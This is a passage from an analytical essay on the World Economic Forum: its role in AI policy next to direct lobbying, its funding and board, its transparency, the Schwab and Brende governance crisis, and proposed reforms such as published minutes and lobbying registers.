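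Since then the largest AI companies have gained closer access to the leaders. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to the G7 summit in Évian, where they discussed regulation and infrastructure with heads of government over lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. The executives might have struggled to get such a meeting at Davos, but they had no vote on the summit's nine declarations. The declarations also show the risk of relying too much on citations, since they did not refer even to the G7's own process on artificial intelligence, begun in Hiroshima three years earlier.

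In Washington, AI companies and the government have been able to settle terms directly between themselves. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licences. The government's centre for AI standards has separate agreements with several developers to test models before release. On 29 September AI executives signed a commitment at the White House. Seven companies had signed an earlier one there in July 2023, promising, among other things, to let outsiders test their systems.

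Direct lobbying, as on the AI Act, can leave better evidence of influence than anything the Forum has done on artificial intelligence. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace binding rules for the most capable models with codes of conduct. Mistral, a French start-up with a former digital minister among its advisers, had argued against binding rules for these models. The governments only partly succeeded, because the final law puts obligations on the models' developers.

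Companies had more success over timing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms publicly asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay that November, and by the summer of 2026 the EU had postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The companies' request may not fully explain the delay, since the technical standards needed for compliance were also late. But they made a specific request on a known date to the institution that could grant it, and later got most of what they asked for. The Forum's supporters and critics have not yet documented a comparable sequence for its work on artificial intelligence.

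### Whether technology companies need the Forum

The largest companies do not need the Forum to reach governments. The Forum's own *Making sense of Davos* made this point in 2012, and the events of 2026 support it for artificial intelligence. This weakens both the charge that the Forum is the companies' way into government and the Forum's claim to be indispensable, because governments and AI companies can reach each other without it.

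The Forum probably matters more to organisations that are not invited to Évian. A medium-sized software company or a hospital group that uses artificial intelligence may have no office in Brussels, and a small country's technology minister may never get a meeting with the head of OpenAI. For them, an expert group at the Forum could be the best way into the discussion. Such groups may also be useful before any ministry has a policy to lobby about, as with the council on the Arctic that Garsten and Sörbom observed. AI agents could be another such subject, though this early stage may be short because governments are already writing guidance on them.

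Elite influence on digital policy could therefore be large while the Forum's share of it is small. A critic could show that AI companies had weakened a law without showing that the Forum was involved. Even if the Forum achieved little, voters were not necessarily in charge. The NETmundial Initiative failed, but ten years later chief executives were sitting with presidents on a UN agency's commission.

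Asking what would have happened without the Forum can understate its influence. If a company promotes the same proposal through a trade association, a friendly ministry, an OECD working group and the Forum, and any one of them would have been enough to get it into a law, then removing any one of the four would change nothing, even though together they produced the result. The Forum could be one of several such routes, and a researcher who tested each separately would conclude that none of them mattered.

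Researchers could get around this problem by studying companies that have fewer other ways to reach officials. The European Commission publishes records of many of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, so a researcher could compare small technology companies that joined the AI Governance Alliance with similar ones that did not. If the members got more meetings after joining and the others did not, the alliance was probably helping them reach officials. The researcher could then check whether anything those companies asked for appeared in later drafts.

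## Who pays, who is invited and who can hold the Forum to account

A researcher who traced a company's request through the Forum into a law would still have to decide whether that was wrong. Objections to the Forum's role usually concern who took part, what happened in private or who benefited.

### Three tests of legitimacy

Political scientists classify such objections using terms they developed mainly for the European Union, which has long faced similar complaints. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on whether the people affected have a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the results serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, fair and competent, and whether anyone has to answer for it.

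Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for limited public participation, and that strong participation can partly make up for poor results. An independent central bank relies on the first when it asks people to judge it by inflation. A well-run process cannot make up for failure on both participation and results, but a badly run one can make people doubt participation and results that would otherwise seem acceptable.

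These tests suit bodies that make binding decisions. Governments are free to ignore the Forum, so its defenders can fairly ask for a lower standard. That seems right for a panel discussion in Davos, but it is less convincing when a centre carrying the Forum's name helps to draft a country's data law. A sensible standard would be stricter the closer the Forum's work comes to a decision.

### What companies pay for

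The Austrian Parliament's *Das Weltwirtschaftsforum* (2026) describes the Forum as a private foundation under Swiss law. The Forum therefore has no members in the legal sense. Its trustees choose their own successors. The companies that the Forum calls members and partners pay fees, but neither they nor anyone else who attends can vote out the board. Trade union members, by contrast, can replace their leaders, and the fellows of a scientific academy elect new fellows.

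The Forum's revenue was about 440 million Swiss francs in the year to June 2024, roughly seven times the figure for 2000–01. Companies pay more for deeper involvement. In 2011 basic membership cost $52,000 a year, an "Industry Partner" paid $263,000 and a "Strategic Partner" $527,000, and each ticket to Davos cost another $19,000. The Forum raised its annual fees by 20 per cent in 2014, taking the top tier from 500,000 to 600,000 francs.

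A fee of 600,000 francs is about 0.14 per cent of the Forum's revenue of 440 million. The Forum could afford to lose a large company, even one that also pays for projects and events. This supports its claim that no single funder controls it. In its latest accounts, the Forum reports low exposure to market risks because of "the diversity of its revenues". But large companies can buy deeper involvement in a way that campaign groups cannot.

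In January 2015 the Swiss government recognised the Forum as an "other international body" under its law on the international organisations it hosts. The status is unusual for an organisation that companies finance, and critics object to the Forum's tax exemption. Recognition did not make the Forum an intergovernmental organisation or give any state a vote in it.

Under Swiss law, a federal authority checks that foundations use their money for their stated purpose, and an outside auditor examines the Forum's accounts. The Forum also has an audit and risk committee, and an internal team vets the suitability of partners. These checks can catch misuse of funds, but they don't require the Forum to invite more trade unionists or to show that its advice on artificial intelligence was good.

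### Who is in the room

*The Economist* counted the participants at Davos in 2014 by group. Its figures add up to 2,622 people:

| Group | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1,595 | 61% |
| Government | 364 | 14% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 246 | 9% |
| Press | 234 | 9% |
| Academics | 183 | 7% |

Without the journalists, many of whom were there to report on the meeting, the business share rises to 67 per cent. Garsten and Sörbom found a much lower share, 41 per cent, perhaps because they sampled several Forum meetings, including some with more experts.

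The annual report gives totals but no breakdown by group, so nobody can use it to repeat the calculation for 2026. The 830 chief executives made up about 28 per cent of the almost 3,000 people who attended. That is a minimum for business, since companies also send chairs, lawyers and heads of policy, so comparing it with the 61 per cent does not show that business's share has fallen.

The World Economic Forum publishes the names and positions of all 28 members of its board of trustees. Fifteen hold posts in companies or investment firms, including Larry Fink and Philipp Hildebrand, who both work for the asset manager BlackRock. The count rises to 16 with Al Gore, who is better known as a former US vice-president and climate campaigner but also chairs an investment firm. The heads of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the World Food Programme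 are also trustees, as are the president of Singapore and the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. No trustee is listed as a trade union leader.

Paula Ingabire, the Rwandan technology minister who praised her country's data law in Forum publications, is now a trustee too. Her role is public, but it makes her a less independent source on the Forum's achievements and puts her in an awkward position whenever her ministry has to judge the Forum's advice.

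The Forum therefore does poorly on input as a representative body. It describes its meetings as bringing together all the groups with a stake in the world's problems, but, as Gleckman complains, the convener decides which groups those are. The description also makes it harder to accept a defence the Forum could offer, that it never set out to represent the public and that governments can consult whomever else they like.

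### What the public can see

The Forum is more open than its reputation suggests. The World Economic Forum's *Stakeholder metrics and disclosures* reports that livestreamed sessions from Davos in 2026 received 32 million views. Anyone can read the Forum's reports, its accounts and the names of its executives. The accounts disclose that it has borrowed US dollars worth 95 million francs and agreed to cover any deficit of the foundation behind the Young Global Leaders programme.

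The public has little information about the private meetings and drafting where influence would start. A viewer can watch a minister and a chief executive discuss artificial intelligence on stage, but not their private meeting an hour later. The reports seldom identify who proposed a recommendation or who argued against it. The board also works in private. When Bloomberg asked about a discussion of the next chair for its article *Lagarde Is Still Being Pursued by the WEF for Its Top Job*, a spokesperson replied that the Forum does not comment on confidential board meetings.

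The World Economic Forum's *Our leadership and governance* names legitimacy, accountability and transparency among the Forum's guiding principles. The Forum therefore asks for more trust than most private organisations, many of which keep their board meetings confidential. The past two years have tested those principles.

### The crisis of 2025 and 2026

For most of the Forum's history, Schwab chaired the board that was supposed to supervise him. He resigned on 21 April 2025 with immediate effect, telling the trustees that he was entering his 88th year. *The Wall Street Journal* soon reported that the board had opened an investigation because of an anonymous letter from whistleblowers. They accused Schwab and his wife, Hilde, of mixing their private affairs with the Forum's finances, and complained about the treatment of staff. Schwab denied wrongdoing.

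The Forum had auditors, trustees and a federal supervisor throughout this period, but it took an anonymous letter to start the inquiry. This suggests that some employees did not trust the ordinary channels, though it does not prove that the allegations were true. In an earlier case, the Forum's chief executive, José María Figueres, resigned in 2004 over more than $900,000 in undeclared consultancy fees from Alcatel, a telecoms company.

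The most important allegation for public policy concerned the competitiveness rankings. In July 2025 the Swiss newspaper *SonntagsZeitung* reported that investigators had found signs of political interference by Schwab. In one case he allegedly worried that supporters of Brexit would exploit a rise in Britain's ranking. Schwab rejected the accusation. If it were true, the damage would go well beyond the Forum, because governments and UN officials have treated the index as a neutral measurement. A minister might have defended a reform by citing a ranking that somebody had adjusted for diplomatic reasons.

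In early August the trustees received a confidential 37-page report on the inquiry, according to Swissinfo's *The Davos set in decline*. The Forum then announced that the law firms Homburger and Covington & Burling had found no evidence of "material wrongdoing" by either of the Schwabs. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé who had become interim chair in April, resigned and complained of a toxic environment. Fink and André Hoffmann, vice-chair of the drug company Roche, took over as interim co-chairs.

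The finding deserves weight because two outside firms spent months investigating. But the board commissioned the inquiry, received the results and decided what to publish, and several trustees had served under Schwab for years. Because the report is confidential, outsiders cannot check what the lawyers concluded about the rankings or what they counted as "material". The World Bank handled a similar problem more openly. In 2021 it published its lawyers' report on irregularities in *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries, and stopped producing the ranking.

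Børge Brende, the Forum's president and chief executive, resigned in February 2026 after scrutiny of his contacts with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. In the press release, Brende did not mention Epstein and said he wanted the Forum to carry on "without distractions" (World Economic Forum, 2026). The co-chairs wrote in the same release that outside counsel had completed a review and found "no additional concerns beyond what has been previously disclosed". As before, the board chose the reviewers and the public received only a summary, which was two sentences long.

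Alois Zwinggi replaced Brende, at first on an interim basis. Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) reports that the trustees voted unanimously on 4 December 2026 to offer the chair to Lagarde, who has announced that she will leave the European Central Bank on 7 February, nearly nine months early. Fink and Hoffmann will stay until she starts in the second half of March. EconoTimes' *World Economic Forum Offers Lagarde Top Job After ECB Departure* (2026) reports that the appointment depends on an assessment by the central bank's ethics committee.

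Daily Sabah's *Lagarde plans to serve full ECB term* relays a *Financial Times* report that Schwab and Lagarde had privately discussed the succession for years before the vote, including the timing and even accommodation. She will appear at Davos in January as the incoming chair, Moneycab's *WEF wählt EZB-Chefin Christine Lagarde zur neuen Präsidentin* (2026) notes, while she is still in charge of the euro area's interest rates. Any central bank president would probably attend anyway, but the audience will include banks that the European Central Bank supervises, and some of them may soon help finance her next employer.

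Lagarde will also inherit an unfinished reform. In June 2026 the co-chairs proposed a smaller board with more concentrated power, but the trustees refused, according to Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026). The Forum's rules limit trustees to three terms of three years. Bilanz's *Amtsdauer einiger Stiftungsräte des WEF widerspricht Regeln* (2026) found that six of the 28 have served ten years or more, including Lagarde, who joined the board's predecessor in 2008. The board's failure to apply its own term limits slows turnover, and the trustees could fix this without anyone's permission.

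### Judging the Forum by its results

The Forum's best defence is its results. If CEPI's vaccines prevent an epidemic, few people will care that its founders announced it at an invitation-only meeting. But the Forum can earn legitimacy from results only if it shows that it helped to produce them, and for most digital policy it has not.

Someone other than the Forum would also need to judge whether its projects had good results, because its impact reports describe successes that it or its partners selected. An independent evaluation could choose projects at random, include ones that governments abandoned, such as Known Traveller, and consult the people subject to the new rules.

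### Proposed remedies

Publishing minutes would be the most direct way to address the secrecy. The usual objection is that people speak less frankly when they expect to be quoted, and would move the real conversation somewhere private. The European Central Bank, Lagarde's present employer, has a compromise. It publishes accounts of its monetary policy meetings that set out the arguments without naming who made them. The Forum could do the same for any closed session on public policy, and add a list of participants. Even this would discourage some guests, because readers could use the list to guess who made an argument, such as a defence of oil when only one oil company attended.

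A lobbying register would instead require ministers to publish whom they met at Davos and what they discussed, much as senior officials of the European Commission already do for meetings with lobbyists. Registers work best for scheduled meetings about a specific request. They would miss a chance conversation over dinner, and they are poorly suited to the "deep lobbying" that Garsten and Sörbom describe. But a register still looks like the most useful of these proposals, because a government can introduce one without the Forum's consent and the entries would give researchers dates to compare with drafts of laws.

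Others want to balance the seats by fixing shares for business, governments and civil society. If business had been limited to a third of the places in 2014, the Forum would have had to turn away about 720 of its 1,595 business guests. Companies pay for the meeting, so it would need another source of money, perhaps governments, whose taxpayers might reasonably refuse. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as civil society. Balance is more practical in the small groups that draft policy, where adding three patients' representatives or privacy experts is easy and may change the text.

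The simplest proposal is to keep ministers away from Davos. Boris Johnson told British ministers not to attend in 2020, though his chancellor, Sajid Javid, still went. Poilievre promised to ban his ministers from the Forum if he became Canada's prime minister, but he lost the 2025 election. A ban sends a clear message to voters who distrust Davos. However, ministers could still meet the same executives in London or Ottawa, perhaps with less publicity, and they would lose an efficient way to meet members of other governments. Ministers from small countries would lose more than those from Britain or Canada, because they find such meetings harder to arrange elsewhere.

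### Whether the Davos order is losing its hold

All these remedies assume that the Forum will continue to matter. Katharina Pistor, a legal scholar at Columbia University, was among those who argued in 2026 that the Davos order is already losing its influence. A good deal of evidence supports this if "the Davos order" means open markets and cooperation under common rules. The United States has raised tariffs on its allies, and in January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former trustee of the Forum, told the Davos audience that the world was going through "a rupture, not a transition".

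The meeting shows few signs of decline. The number of Forum partners grew by 5 per cent in the year to June 2026, and the Forum's co-chairs reported record participation by political leaders.

Both views can be right, because leaders may find a meeting more useful when they no longer agree on the rules. Donald Trump used Davos in 2026 to launch his Board of Peace, a body whose members he invites himself. He needed the Forum's audience but had little need for its ideas about stakeholders. If more leaders treat Davos this way, the Forum could become busier but have less influence over what people discuss there. Changing its board would then do little to make those leaders' deals more open. Registers of officials' meetings would still help, since they apply wherever officials meet.
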